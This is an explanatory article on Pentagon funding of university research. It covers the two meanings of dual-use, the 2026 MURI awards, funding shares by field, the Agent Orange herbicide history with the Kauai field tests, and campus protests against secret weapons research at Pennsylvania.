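# Military funding of university research: how defence grants shape what is studied and published, and who decides what is too risky

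## What military research money is and what "dual-use" means

Military funding of university research is money that armed forces and defence ministries pay to universities for work in science and engineering. It is largest in the United States, where many academic scientists worked on weapons during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress founded the Office of Naval Research so that the Navy would keep supporting science in peacetime. The Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research do the same for the other services. All three belong to the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

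The Pentagon pays for university research ranging from studies of fungal networks and ocean currents to the engineering of sonar for submarines. Critics say this money turns academic work into a source of weapons. Defenders reply that knowledge has military uses whoever pays for it, and that a country is entitled to defend itself. Both sides use the term "dual-use", which has two meanings.

### Two meanings of dual-use

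In engineering and defence policy, dual-use research is research whose results can have both civilian and military uses. One example is microcontact printing, a way of stamping patterns of molecules onto a surface, which grew out of Pentagon-funded work on self-assembling materials. Engineers and biologists now use it widely in microelectronics, surface chemistry and cell biology, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which carries a Pentagon press release. Improvements in microelectronics can be used in both telephones and missiles.

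Biologists usually use "dual-use" differently, to mean research that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that they had added a gene for an immune-system protein to the mousepox virus. The scientists hoped to make mice infertile, and no army had requested the work. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and some vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and other scientists worried that the same change to smallpox might defeat the vaccine.

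The two meanings of "dual-use" raise different problems. When the Navy wants better sonar, the military user is lawful and often the sponsor, and people argue about whether a university should help. With the mousepox virus, nobody wanted the harmful use, and people argued about whether scientists should have done the experiment or published the results. Calling a project dual-use because the Navy might benefit does not show that it is dangerous.

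The line between civilian and military research depends partly on how people label projects. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) describe a debate about military funding in Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. Participants separated weapons research from other research, and classed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" because the university had not mounted weapons on it.

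### How the money reaches a university

The Pentagon divides its research and development budget into eight categories, and arguments about universities mostly concern the first two. Category 6.1 funds basic research, which is done to gain knowledge without a specific product in mind. Category 6.2 funds applied research, which is directed at a defined military need. Later categories pay for technology demonstrations, prototypes and improvements to systems already in service.

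The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) reprints the official definition of basic research, known as 6.1. It is study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", but in fields "related to long-term national security needs". A 6.1 project therefore need not lead to any device, but the Pentagon expects the field to matter to defence eventually.

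In 2022, basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the Pentagon's research and development spending, and basic research got about a third as much as applied. Widder and colleagues cite these figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

The legal form of the payment also affects how freely researchers can work and publish. Under a grant, the government gives a university money for a public purpose, buys nothing for its own direct use, and does not expect its officials to take a substantial part in the work. A cooperative agreement is the same except that officials are substantially involved. Under a contract, the government buys something and can specify what it gets. The Pentagon normally uses grants to pay universities for fundamental research, whose unclassified results the researchers are free to publish. For more sensitive work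 it normally uses contracts, which may restrict how the researchers carry out the project and may give the Pentagon prepublication review, the right to read a paper before it appears and sometimes to change or stop it.

Academics usually learn what research the Pentagon hopes to fund by reading a solicitation, an agency's public call for proposals. Officials then judge each proposal on its scientific merit and its relevance to the military.

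### One round of selection: the MURI awards of October 2026

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, or MURI, has funded teams from several disciplines since 1985, and all of its money is for basic research. In March 2025 the three service research offices opened a new round with 22 topics: five from the Air Force, eight from the Army and nine from the Navy. Some sound remote from war. The Army office wanted to decipher "the hidden language of fungal networks", and the Navy office wanted to know how deep ocean currents relate to the shape of the seabed. Others are more closely related to weapons, such as the Navy's topic on how gases interact with heat-resistant materials in hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound. The topic descriptions let applicants choose their own approach.

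Teams began with a white paper, an outline of at most four pages that had to describe the research problem, their approach and the "potential impact on DoD capabilities". The official in charge of the topic read the outlines, alone or with a panel of other government experts, and told each team informally whether a full proposal was worth writing. The Pentagon received 451 white papers and 74 full proposals. Discouraged teams could still apply, so the drop presumably reflects some teams' own decisions as well as the officials' advice.

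The Office of Naval Research lists seven criteria for the full proposals:

- the scientific and technical merit of the research
- its potential to advance fundamental understanding of the topic
- its potential relevance and contribution to the Pentagon's mission
- the qualifications and availability of the investigators
- the facilities and equipment
- links with defence laboratories, industry and others who do defence research
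- a realistic and reasonable cost.

Outside scientists could advise once they had signed non-disclosure agreements, but only government personnel could decide.

On 29 October 2026 the Pentagon announced 20 awards, totalling $150 million, to teams at 57 American institutions. The average award is $7.5 million over five years. About 27% of the full proposals succeeded, and there was roughly one award for every 23 white papers. At least two of the 22 topics received no award.

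Military relevance came into this process when the services chose the topics, when teams described the effect on military capabilities, and when officials scored the proposals. The Pentagon's announcement doesn't say how many teams lost on relevance and how many on scientific quality, so its numbers can't show how much relevance changed the outcome or whether it outweighed merit.

The Pentagon's influence continues after selection. The Office of Naval Research credits the programme's success to "close management" by service officials and their "active role in providing research guidance". This doesn't fit well with the idea of a grant as money that officials hand over and then mostly leave alone.

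### How much money, and in which fields

US universities spent $10.2 billion of Pentagon money on research and development in fiscal year 2024, which for most of them ran from July 2023 to June 2024. The figure comes from *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the statistical office of the National Science Foundation, a civilian research funder. Pentagon money made up 8.7% of all academic research spending and 15.7% of the federally funded part. It grew by 12.5% in a year and has roughly doubled since 2014, without adjusting for inflation, while federal research money as a whole grew by about 70%.

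The share varies greatly between fields. The shares below are derived from the same report and the centre's companion table, *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

| Field, fiscal year 2024 | Pentagon money ($ million) | Share of federal money | Share of money from all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 10,174 | 15.7% | 8.7% |
| Engineering, total | 5,450 | 44.7% | 28.3% |
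| Aerospace engineering | 1,064 | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,939 | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| Mechanical engineering | 874 | 49.9% | 34.0% |
| Computer and information sciences | 1,151 | 44.3% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 202 | 27.7% | 17.3% |
| Physical sciences | 810 | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Life sciences | 1,851 | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Social sciences | 95 | 7.4% | 2.4% |

The Pentagon's share of university research funding varies widely by field. It pays for more than half of all university research in aerospace engineering, while a biologist can spend a whole career without meeting a Pentagon official. Its share in the physical sciences is close to the average, although people often think these fields depend on military money.

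Universities differ as much as fields do. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues. The University of Texas at Austin got $393 million of its $1.37 billion in research funding from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2025, according to the statistics centre's survey results reported in UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). That was more than twice what it received from the National Science Foundation, although no other university received more from the foundation.

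Much of this money does not fund basic research. The Science Coalition's *Enhancing National Security and Protecting the Homeland*, a briefing from a group of research universities that lobbies for federal science funding, puts universities' share of the Pentagon's basic research budget at nearly half. That budget was under $3 billion a year in the early 2020s, so universities received less than $1.5 billion a year from it, while they spent $7 billion or more of Pentagon money annually. Most of the rest must have funded applied research and development.

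Much of that work happens in 15 university-affiliated research centers, which universities run under long-term Pentagon contracts and where staff can often do classified work. The center in Austin works on satellite navigation and on the sonar aboard every US Navy submarine. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore accounted for $2.55 billion of the university's $4.13 billion in research spending in fiscal year 2024, though not all of that came from the Pentagon. Penn State (2026) reported that its total research spending rose by $32.2 million in 2025–26, while funding for its largely Pentagon-funded Applied Research Laboratory rose by $48.2 million, which means spending on the rest of its research fell.

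Both sides of the dispute argue mostly about basic research, which is the smaller part of what the Pentagon buys from universities.

### The argument that the funding makes research dual-use

Critics have argued against military money on campus since at least the Vietnam War. Widder and colleagues, who studied Pentagon solicitations for artificial intelligence research, make a recent version of the argument. The general argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

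If a funder ranks proposals partly by military need, the projects it selects will lean towards that need, even if all of them are good science. The MURI rules give some support for this. But academics also influence what the funder asks for. Widder and colleagues describe "mutual enlistment", in which the Pentagon builds its calls for proposals around what academics already find promising, and academics then answer those calls. For example, an official who asks for work on fungal networks has probably been talking to people who study fungi.

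Researchers then go where the funding is. In a field where the Pentagon pays for half the work, a young academic who avoids its money gives up a large part of the available support. The Office of Naval Research also recruits academics early in their careers, with grants typically worth $750,000 over three years for young investigators whose work shows "outstanding promise for supporting the Department of War". Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to frame problems as the Pentagon does, and that the label "basic" gives them "moral wiggle room" to think of their work as unconnected with killing. This is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers can add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the work they had already planned. To show that the money changed the research, we would need to know what the same people would have done without it.

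Few dispute the next step, that the results contribute to military capability. The Pentagon gives this as a reason for the spending. The Science Coalition, which is on the other side of the argument, lists missile interception and battlefield communications among the products of basic university research.

Critics conclude from all this that military funding makes research dual-use. This could mean that the money changes which knowledge universities produce, so that they produce more that is useful in war and less of something else. The earlier steps of the argument support that reading, though it is uncertain whether researchers really change course. The conclusion could also mean that a particular result is military because the Pentagon paid for it. That does not follow, since the same equation would be just as useful to an army if a charity had paid for it.

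### The case for the funding

Defenders of military funding argue that who pays for research does not change whether the resulting knowledge is useful in war. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus at a civilian institute in Berlin in 1938, and within seven years atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The mousepox experiment was about pest control. On this view, a university that turned away every military sponsor would still produce knowledge that armies could use, and it might pay less attention to those uses.

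Defenders add that open basic research benefits everyone, because academics publish it and a hospital, a company or a foreign rival can read it as easily as the Pentagon can. Military money helped develop microcontact printing, which cell biologists now use. The Pentagon spent $1.85 billion on the life sciences at universities in fiscal year 2024, more than it spent on computing, and over two thirds of the life sciences money went to the health sciences. Nobody has promised that a civilian agency would replace this money if the Pentagon withdrew. The defence based on openness depends on the freedom to publish, so it does little to justify classified work at a university-affiliated research center.

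The most direct defence of military research funding is that democracies have enemies, and their armed forces need radar, navigation and secure communications that work. The Science Coalition argues that university research protects American service members, and that China is investing heavily in the same technologies and drawing its civilian academics into defence work. The coalition's members receive the money, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. If it is right for a country to defend itself, somebody has to do the research, and a person who accepts the protection but refuses to help leaves the job to others. Critics answer that grant holders cannot choose which wars their research is used in, and that the forces defending a democracy may use the same equipment in a war that many of its citizens think unjust.

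These defences are not fully consistent. If the sponsor made no difference to what scientists discover, the Pentagon could leave basic research to the National Science Foundation and read the journals. It pays for research because it expects to gain something extra from choosing the topics and having contact with the researchers. Anyone who defends the money by saying it gives the country a military edge has accepted much of what critics say about it steering research, and is arguing that the steering is justified.

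### Four questions

Neither argument can be settled in general, because research projects differ in who controls them. Four questions bring the differences out.

In the MURI round, the military services chose the topics and academics chose how to approach them. A scientist who answers such a call has less say over the topic than one who brings an idea to a funder.

The claim that everyone benefits has some support if the researchers could publish their work, but much less if a sponsor could hold a paper back.

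The critics' argument requires that research results actually reach the armed forces, and a sentence about military relevance in a grant proposal does not show that they do. The results may also be used by someone neither the scientist nor the sponsor had in mind.

An academic can decline to apply for a military grant, but an aerospace engineer loses far more by doing so than a biologist does. Universities, governments and funders can also refuse, but the people on whom an army uses the results usually have no say.

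## Herbicide research and Agent Orange, 1941–1971

Agent Orange was a mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. US forces sprayed it over South Vietnam in the 1960s, mostly to strip leaves from forests and sometimes to kill crops. Both compounds came out of research on how plants grow, some of it at universities. Critics of military research funding can therefore cite Agent Orange as university research that became a weapon, although a professor suggested the weapon more than a year before the Army gave his university a contract to work on it.

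### From plant hormones to a proposal for war

In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis described experiments on grass seedlings, which bend towards light. The seedlings did not bend if the Darwins covered or cut off their tips, even though the bend forms lower down the shoot. The Darwins concluded that some influence travels down from the tip. Early in the twentieth century other researchers showed that the influence was a chemical. The seedlings still bent when the researchers separated the tip from the rest of the shoot with gelatin, which chemicals can pass through, but not when they used a thin sheet of mica. Chemists later isolated indole-3-acetic acid, which turned out to be the main natural hormone behind the bending. It made plants grow at low doses but killed them at higher ones.

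In 1941 Ezra Kraus, who chaired the botany department at the University of Chicago, proposed that farmers could use high doses of growth regulators as selective weedkillers, which kill some plants and spare others. He began screening for compounds more stable than the natural hormone. The research was still agricultural at this point, including a parallel search that one of his former doctoral students ran at the Department of Agriculture's research centre in Beltsville, Maryland.

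A few days after the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, Kraus wrote a memo to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, a civilian body that advises the government, proposing that the country develop herbicides as weapons. He offered a "simple means of destruction of rice crops", Japan's staple food, and suggested that spraying enemy forests would kill the trees and expose hidden military depots. US forces used herbicides on both rice crops and forests in Vietnam twenty years later.

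The committee secretly advised the War Department on biological warfare. Vogel (2021) writes in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* that Ira Baldwin, a soil microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin, learned of this work only when an Army colonel summoned him to a meeting at the Academy in December 1942. Scientists there had been studying since the previous autumn whether germs would make practical weapons. Vogel finds that the scientists who went on working for the military had motives ranging from patriotism to money.

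Young (2006), in *The History of the US Department of Defense Programs for the Testing*, written for the Pentagon, dates the start of the military work to 1943, when the Army contracted the University of Chicago to study the effects of 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T on crops. Young writes that the idea of destroying enemy harvests came from that research, but Kraus's memo shows that the idea was older than the contract. The Army did not need a grant to interest Kraus in military work. But he was writing to a committee that existed to find such ideas, so this looks like an early case of the mutual enlistment that Widder and colleagues describe.

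Wartime secrecy limited what scientists could publish. In 1942 two researchers reported openly that 2,4-D strongly stimulates plant growth. Kraus added the compound to the tests at Chicago and Beltsville, and was among those who discovered that it was a powerful weedkiller. Scientists in Britain discovered this independently. The discovery was kept secret from farmers as well as the enemy until late in the war.

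### What the Army added at Camp Detrick

In 1944 the Army's Chemical Warfare Service began a much larger search at Camp Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland, which later became Fort Detrick. By late 1945 its scientists had tested about a thousand substances on food crops, there or in field trials elsewhere. They concentrated on destroying crops and did only limited work on stripping leaves from trees. They judged 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T the most effective, although later tests showed that both were less effective against grain. The Army bought substantial stocks of herbicide and aerial spraying equipment but never used them in the Second World War.

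Universities continued to contribute after 1945. Detrick's staff took in compounds from private companies and from university scientists working in other areas of chemistry, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994). The staff judged each compound on criteria including cost, effectiveness at low doses and harmlessness to people and animals. This screening still let through 2,4,5-T, which carried a highly toxic contaminant.

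The research continued through the 1950s. The Army prepared herbicides for the Korean War but again didn't use them. British forces sprayed crops and jungle while fighting insurgents in Malaya. In 1959 a team from Detrick sprayed four square miles of woodland at Camp Drum in New York State. The trees generally died, and the Army's evaluators judged that visibility had improved by nearly 100%.

Farmers would very probably have got these chemicals without the Army, because the search for selective weedkillers began with farming in mind and British scientists found 2,4-D separately. Farmers used the chemicals widely after the war. *Inventing Ecocide* (Zierler, 2008), a history of the campaign against herbicidal warfare, credits herbicides and pesticides together with dramatic increases in harvests around the world. Both compounds had civilian and military uses from the start, regardless of who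 paid for the research.

The Army paid for work that farmers had no reason to do. Its scientists looked for the best ways to destroy food crops and developed the means to spray herbicides from military aircraft. Young stresses that the Pentagon developed its "tactical" herbicides specifically for combat and did not simply ship farm herbicides to Vietnam. After nearly two decades of this work, the military had a weapon ready to try, which Kraus's memo alone would not have given it.

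### Did Arthur Galston's thesis lead to Agent Orange?

A popular account traces Agent Orange to another botanist, Arthur Galston. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, an online reference work on embryos and development, his doctoral dissertation on the flowering of soybeans "led others to develop Agent Orange". Galston later became one of the best-known opponents of the spraying, so in this account he spent years trying to undo the effects of his own discovery.

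Neither the idea of attacking plants in war nor the discovery and selection of the chemicals in Agent Orange depended on Galston's study of soybean flowers. Kraus had already put the idea on paper in December 1941. The screening of growth regulators at Chicago and Beltsville, and separate work in Britain, showed that 2,4-D could kill weeds. The Army chose both ingredients of Agent Orange from the many substances it tested at Detrick.

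Galston's findings may still have been among the many that Detrick's scientists consulted, since they drew on university research and were interested in any chemical that disturbed plant growth. He would then be one contributor to a broad field of research rather than the source of Agent Orange.

Kraus volunteered the idea, knowing exactly what he was suggesting. In the popular version of the story, the military puts an innocent result to a use the scientist never imagined. The difference matters for the argument about military funding.

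### The spraying in Vietnam

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began testing herbicides in Vietnam in August 1961 with help from Detrick's crops division. William Godel, a deputy director of ARPA, seems to have first pushed for the tests, with encouragement from South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. On 10 August a helicopter sprayed roadside trees and fields of rice and manioc.

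In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, endorsed a plan to spray 334 square miles of crops and 200 square miles of forest, but warned that the United States must avoid accusations of chemical or biological warfare. President Kennedy approved a much smaller programme. When officials brought him a plan to clear about 300 miles of roadside, he cut it to 16 miles. Washington controlled each defoliation mission until late 1962 and crop destruction until July 1964, then handed the decisions to officials in Saigon.

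The programme grew enormously under President Johnson, and nearly 80% of the spraying took place between 1966 and 1969. In all, US forces sprayed about 73 million litres of herbicide over roughly 26,000 square kilometres, or 15% of South Vietnam's land area. They sprayed most of that land more than once. Agent Orange made up about 63% of the total. Another 28% was Agent White, which also contained 2,4-D, and 7% was Agent Blue, an arsenic compound that the military used against rice. About a tenth of the sprayed area was farmland and most of the rest was forest.

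These are updated estimates. The Institute of Medicine gives an older figure, from Air Force records, of 17.6 million gallons (about 67 million litres) for August 1965 to February 1971. The volumes are similar once the earlier years are added, but the older estimate of the sprayed area is little more than half the newer one.

Officials disagreed about whether the spraying helped. A 1967 study drew on about 2,400 interviews with Vietnamese people who knew how the communist Viet Cong guerrillas operated. It concluded that crop destruction had not seriously reduced the guerrillas' food supply and that peasants were going hungry instead. In 1968 a review for the US ambassador in Saigon estimated that civilians had grown 90% of the crops destroyed the year before. A Pentagon study in 1971 nevertheless considered the military value of herbicides proven. The following year the Army Corps of Engineers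 found that defoliation had been useful in some cases, especially around the edges of bases, but that destroying crops had at most harassed the enemy.

Research that began with seedlings had by now reached the armed forces, and nobody had given the farmers underneath the aircraft a choice.

### The University of Hawaii's field tests

During the war, Detrick wanted faster-acting herbicides. In 1967 it paid the University of Hawaii's agronomy department to test them on tropical vegetation at the university's research station on Kauai. The Army supplied the chemicals and oversaw the work. Young's history for the Pentagon dates the spraying to between July and December 1967 and lists Agent Orange, Agent White and Agent Blue among the herbicides. The sprayed plots covered 232 acres. Environment Hawai'i's *Island Watch* (2000), a local environmental newsletter, counts about 50 defoliants or combinations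 under the Army contract.

The university's agronomists were already spraying Kauai's forests from the air for civilian purposes. *Aerial Herbicidal Control of Hawaii Jungle Vegetation* (Motooka, Saiki and colleagues, January 1967), a bulletin, presented the method as a way to open up jungle for farming in a world short of food. The state government, several chemical companies and Murrayair, a commercial spraying firm, had given labour, materials or equipment. *Pasture Establishment in Tropical Brush Lands by Aerial Herbicide and Seeding Treatments* (Motooka, Plucknett and colleagues, December 1967) reported on using herbicides to turn brush on Kauai into pasture. Three of the four scientists who co-wrote the Army report also co-wrote both civilian reports, and Murrayair flew the Army's trials as well.

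The comparison is unusually good because much the same people worked on the same island at about the same time, with and without a military sponsor. In both cases they sprayed chemicals on tropical vegetation from the air and watched what died, but the goals differed. The farming projects had to leave land on which crops or grass would grow, while the Army mainly wanted to know how fast the leaves would come off and how long they would stay off. This supports both the critics' view that a sponsor shapes the questions researchers ask and the defenders' view that the underlying knowledge serves either purpose.

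The 1968 final report on the Army's results was unclassified, though subject to export controls, and a student journalist later found a copy in the university library.

### The workers on Kauai

The main account of what happened to the station's field workers is *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1985), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York on a lawsuit by two workers and the widow of a third. The three men, William Fraticelli, James Oshita and Masao Takatsuki, had operated equipment or worked in the fields. According to the men, in 1967 they stood beside flagged tractors, which served as targets for the spray plane, and a substance they believed to be Agent Orange "drenched" them. They believed this had also happened twice more. They had no protective clothing and nowhere to shower.

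Young's account partly fits with this. The project's rules required everyone who handled the chemicals to wear gloves, goggles, a respirator, and an apron or coveralls. Young points out that the 1968 report left open whether the same rules covered the flagmen.

All three men later developed cancer. Fraticelli died of lung and kidney cancer in 1981, Oshita had bladder cancer, and Takatsuki had mouth cancer. The court noted that all three smoked heavily and drank, that their medical records never mentioned Agent Orange, and that the one expert who blamed it had never seen them. It dismissed the case and found no admissible evidence that Agent Orange had caused the illnesses. Hawaii's labour department had earlier accepted liability for workers' compensation, awarding about $73,000 to Fraticelli's widow and $23,000 to Oshita. However, the claims listed many toxic chemicals, so the awards do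 not show whether Agent Orange caused the cancers.

Better medical evidence might not have helped the plaintiffs against the government. The appeals court held that the decision to use Agent Orange was a matter of policy, and that US law protects the government from lawsuits over such decisions. In its Supreme Court brief *Clara Fraticelli, et al., Petitioners v. Dow Chemical Company, et al* (1987), the Department of Justice defended that ruling and argued that the protection also covered decisions about how to test the chemical. It accepted that the university had done the tests under a Pentagon contract.

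Some later accounts go further than the court record. The journalism professor Beverly Deepe Keever wrote in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin article *University vulnerable to pitfalls of secret experiments* that nobody warned the workers or the nearby town of Kapaa. She was arguing against a plan for a Navy-sponsored university-affiliated research center at the university. Some details in her article differ from the ruling. For example, she wrote that Oshita was diagnosed with chloracne, a skin disease that dioxin can cause, but the court found no sign of it in his hospital records.

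The leftover chemicals are better documented. The researchers buried them in drums at the end of the trials, and the university dug up the drums in the 1980s after the student journalist began asking questions. The drums sat in a shipping container for about a decade. In 1997 the university received a $1.8 million fine for mishandling hazardous waste, including its failure to dispose of the drums. The Garden Island, a Kauai newspaper, reported 14 drums of contaminated residue at the station, while Environment Hawai'i reported that more than two dozen barrels left the island in April 2000.

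### Why Kauai is missing from the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a list of places outside Vietnam where it tested or stored these herbicides, which veterans use to support claims for disability benefits. An earlier version, reproduced by the veterans' organisation VetsFirst, included the Kauai station, named Agent Orange among the chemicals, and gave dates between June 1967 and February 1968. GAO's *Agent Orange* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, found the list inaccurate and incomplete. The Pentagon then drew up a new one, *2019 DoD List of Locations Where Tactical Herbicides and Their Chemical Components* (2019), which has no entry for Hawaii.

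The Pentagon's Armed Forces Pest Management Board cites Kauai as an example of a site that failed the criteria for its list. Its web page, *DoD List of Locations Where Tactical Herbicides Were Tested, Used and Stored*, says that a test at the Kapaa station on 6 September 1968 involved neither tactical herbicides nor Pentagon personnel. That may be true of that day, but it doesn't account for the trials of Agent Orange there in the second half of 1967, which the Pentagon's own 2006 history describes.

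The list's criteria provide a better explanation. According to Military Times' *New list of Agent Orange test and storage sites* (2020), it covers sites under Pentagon control and other places where service members were present. It leaves out tests by universities, companies and the Department of Agriculture if no service members took part. Young names only civilians in the Kauai trials. The rule makes some sense for a list meant to settle veterans' claims, but it also means that a military test can be left off because the Army hired a university to do it.

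### How scientists tried to stop the spraying

American scientists began objecting to herbicidal warfare in 1964, when the Federation of American Scientists complained that the spraying did not distinguish between fighters and civilians. In January 1966 a group of 29 scientists called the destruction of crops barbarous for the same reason. In February 1967 more than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, petitioned President Johnson to end it. Their campaign opposed the use of an existing weapon, while campaigners elsewhere attacked research contracts, such as the University of Pennsylvania's secret work on chemical and biological weapons.

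According to Zierler, Galston, by then at Yale University, led the campaign. He and other scientists called the destruction of Vietnam's forests "ecocide". They argued that killing plants on that scale would also harm the people and animals that depend on them. They also warned that herbicides were so cheap and easy to make that almost any country or rebel group could copy the tactic.

The spraying continued for several years despite the campaign, and its heaviest years came after the first protests. The Pentagon replied that qualified scientists had judged serious harm unlikely. It then hired the Midwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, to study the ecological effects. The institute reviewed about 1,500 scientific papers, did no fieldwork in Vietnam, and reported in December 1967 that it could not determine the long-term effects.

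### The Bionetics study and the suspension of 1970

The evidence that ended the use of Agent Orange came from a study commissioned by a civilian government agency. In 1965 the National Cancer Institute hired Bionetics Research Laboratories in Maryland to test whether pesticides and industrial chemicals caused cancer, mutations or birth defects. Bionetics found that 2,4,5-T caused many malformations and deaths among the offspring of pregnant mice and rats, and classed it as "probably dangerous". Its report was dated August 1968, but the public did not see it until 1969.

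In the autumn of 1969 Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard University, obtained a copy of the report before its release. Newspapers in Saigon were already reporting claims that the spraying caused birth defects. Meselson and two colleagues took the report to Lee DuBridge, a physicist who was President Nixon's science adviser. DuBridge read it and telephoned David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, while Meselson was still in the room. The two officials agreed at once to restrict 2,4,5-T. That day, 29 October, the White House announced that the military would use it only away from populated areas. The Department of Agriculture was to withdraw its approval for use on food crops from January.

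A few days later Dow Chemical, one of the manufacturers, told DuBridge that a contaminant, not 2,4,5-T itself, had probably caused the birth defects. The contaminant was dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of manufacturing. Dow had known of the danger since 1964, when workers at one of its plants developed chloracne, and had taken steps to keep dioxin levels in its product low. The sample Bionetics tested came from another producer and contained far more dioxin.

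Scientists therefore repeated the tests with purer 2,4,5-T and still found birth defects in mice. According to the Institute of Medicine, however, Bionetics later reanalysed its material and concluded that dioxin alone was responsible. The repeat tests could not rule this out on their own, because the purer samples still contained a little dioxin. On 15 April 1970, before the cause was certain, the government suspended the use of 2,4,5-T on farmland and in places where people were likely to come into contact with it, and Packard cancelled permission for all uses of Agent Orange in Vietnam. Large-scale defoliation ended within weeks.

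The evidence of harm to people was much weaker at the time. A study for the US military command and the South Vietnamese government compared maternity records from 22 hospitals before and after the spraying increased, and found no rise in stillbirths or birth defects. The hospital records later proved unreliable, so the study could not show whether the spraying was safe.

A petition from thousands of scientists had not stopped the spraying, but the Bionetics study of mice and rats led to restrictions within a day of reaching officials who could act on it. One likely reason is that Americans were using the same chemical on food at home. This civilian use also brought the chemical into the study, which a purely military compound would probably have escaped. Dual use therefore exposed a weapon to civilian safety testing, although critics usually treat dual-use research as a way for civilian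 science to produce weapons.

### The end of crop destruction

The suspension did not end crop destruction, because the military used Agent Blue on crops, and Agent Blue contained no 2,4,5-T. In August 1970 Meselson went to Vietnam with three colleagues for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He and John Constable, a doctor on the team, flew over a valley where US forces had sprayed rice fields a few days before. An officer who had helped plan the spraying mission said he thought the rice was for enemy troops because there were too many fields for the few people living there, the fields had recently expanded, and some were on terraces, which he said the local hill peoples did not build.

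Back in the United States, Meselson and Constable compared their photographs with Air Force pictures from 1965 and with the Army's handbook on the hill peoples. They found that every piece of evidence the officer had cited was wrong or misread. Their photographs showed many small dwellings throughout the valley. In November they sent their findings to Ellsworth Bunker, the US ambassador in Saigon; General Creighton Abrams, the US commander in Vietnam; and the secretary of state.

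In September Abrams told Meselson that he thought the herbicide programme was worthless and that it continued because Washington wanted it. Bunker and Abrams ordered a review that month, and in December they recommended phasing out crop destruction. On 26 December Nixon announced a rapid end to herbicide operations, and the last crop mission flew on 7 January 1971. Smaller-scale spraying around US bases continued until October.

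Earlier official studies had found that the harm fell on civilians, yet the spraying had continued, so it is hard to say how much the photographs achieved by themselves. They reached commanders who already doubted the programme, at a time when the war was unpopular and its largest herbicide operation had stopped. Zierler similarly attributes the scientists' success to the declining appeal of fighting communism abroad and growing concern about the global environment. He also considers their achievement seriously limited because they did not stop the spraying earlier, which would have prevented much of the damage.

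The campaigning scientists then tried to prevent herbicides from being used in war again. In late 1969 Nixon had announced that he would ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but his administration held that the treaty covered only weapons used against people. The scientists persuaded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to insist that the US give up herbicides in war as a condition of ratification, and Nixon refused. The deadlock lasted until 1975, when President Gerald Ford overruled his military advisers and renounced the first use of herbicides in war. Ford's order still allows US forces to use herbicides to clear vegetation on their own bases and immediately around them.

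## Campus decisions to end secret weapons research, 1965–1973

Some American scientists campaigned against the herbicide programme, while others joined students in opposing military contracts on their own campuses. Between 1965 and 1973, the University of Pennsylvania, Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each gave up some military work.

The protesters had two objections, which they often made together. The first was that universities exist to spread knowledge, so they should not take on secret work that they cannot publish. Somebody who objected only to secrecy could still accept an open study of missile guidance. The second was that universities should not help to fight the war in Vietnam or build new nuclear missiles, even if they could publish all the work. This objection alone did not rule out a secret study of vaccines.

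### Summit and Spicerack at Pennsylvania

The Pentagon paid for two research projects on chemical and biological warfare, Summit and Spicerack, at the University of Pennsylvania. *Is Chemical Warfare Alive at Columbia?* (1966), an article in the underground antiwar newspaper *Fifth Estate*, reported that Penn's Institute for Cooperative Research did this kind of work in secret and concentrated on how US forces might use such weapons in Vietnam.

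In *Agent Orange on Campus*, Goldstein dates the controversy over secret weapons research at the University of Pennsylvania to 1965–1967. Students, faculty and local residents demonstrated in January 1966, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Vietnam War*, although Fifth Estate dated the campus's interest to that spring. Gaylord Harnwell, the university's president, renewed the projects in the spring despite the demonstration. In October the student newspaper printed a picture of a man climbing into a manhole and asked in the caption whether this was the entrance to a new classified project (*Student protest against military research*, Daily Pennsylvanian, 1966). By the end of the year the Faculty Senate had voted overwhelmingly against secret research.

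Herbert Spiro, a political scientist at the university, explained the objection to secrecy in a letter that The Times printed as *Secret Research at Universities* (1966). He agreed with the newspaper that opposition to the war was a separate matter. He also accepted that researchers sometimes have good reasons to withhold findings, such as public health or consideration for living people, so he did not want to require them to publish everything. He wanted the university to apply its test when it accepted a contract. He thought the damage came from guarding classified papers and judging a university's own members by national security criteria. Harvard already refused secret government research, except during all-out war, and would not administer security clearances. Spiro wrote that scholars who wanted to do military research had plenty of other institutions to go to.

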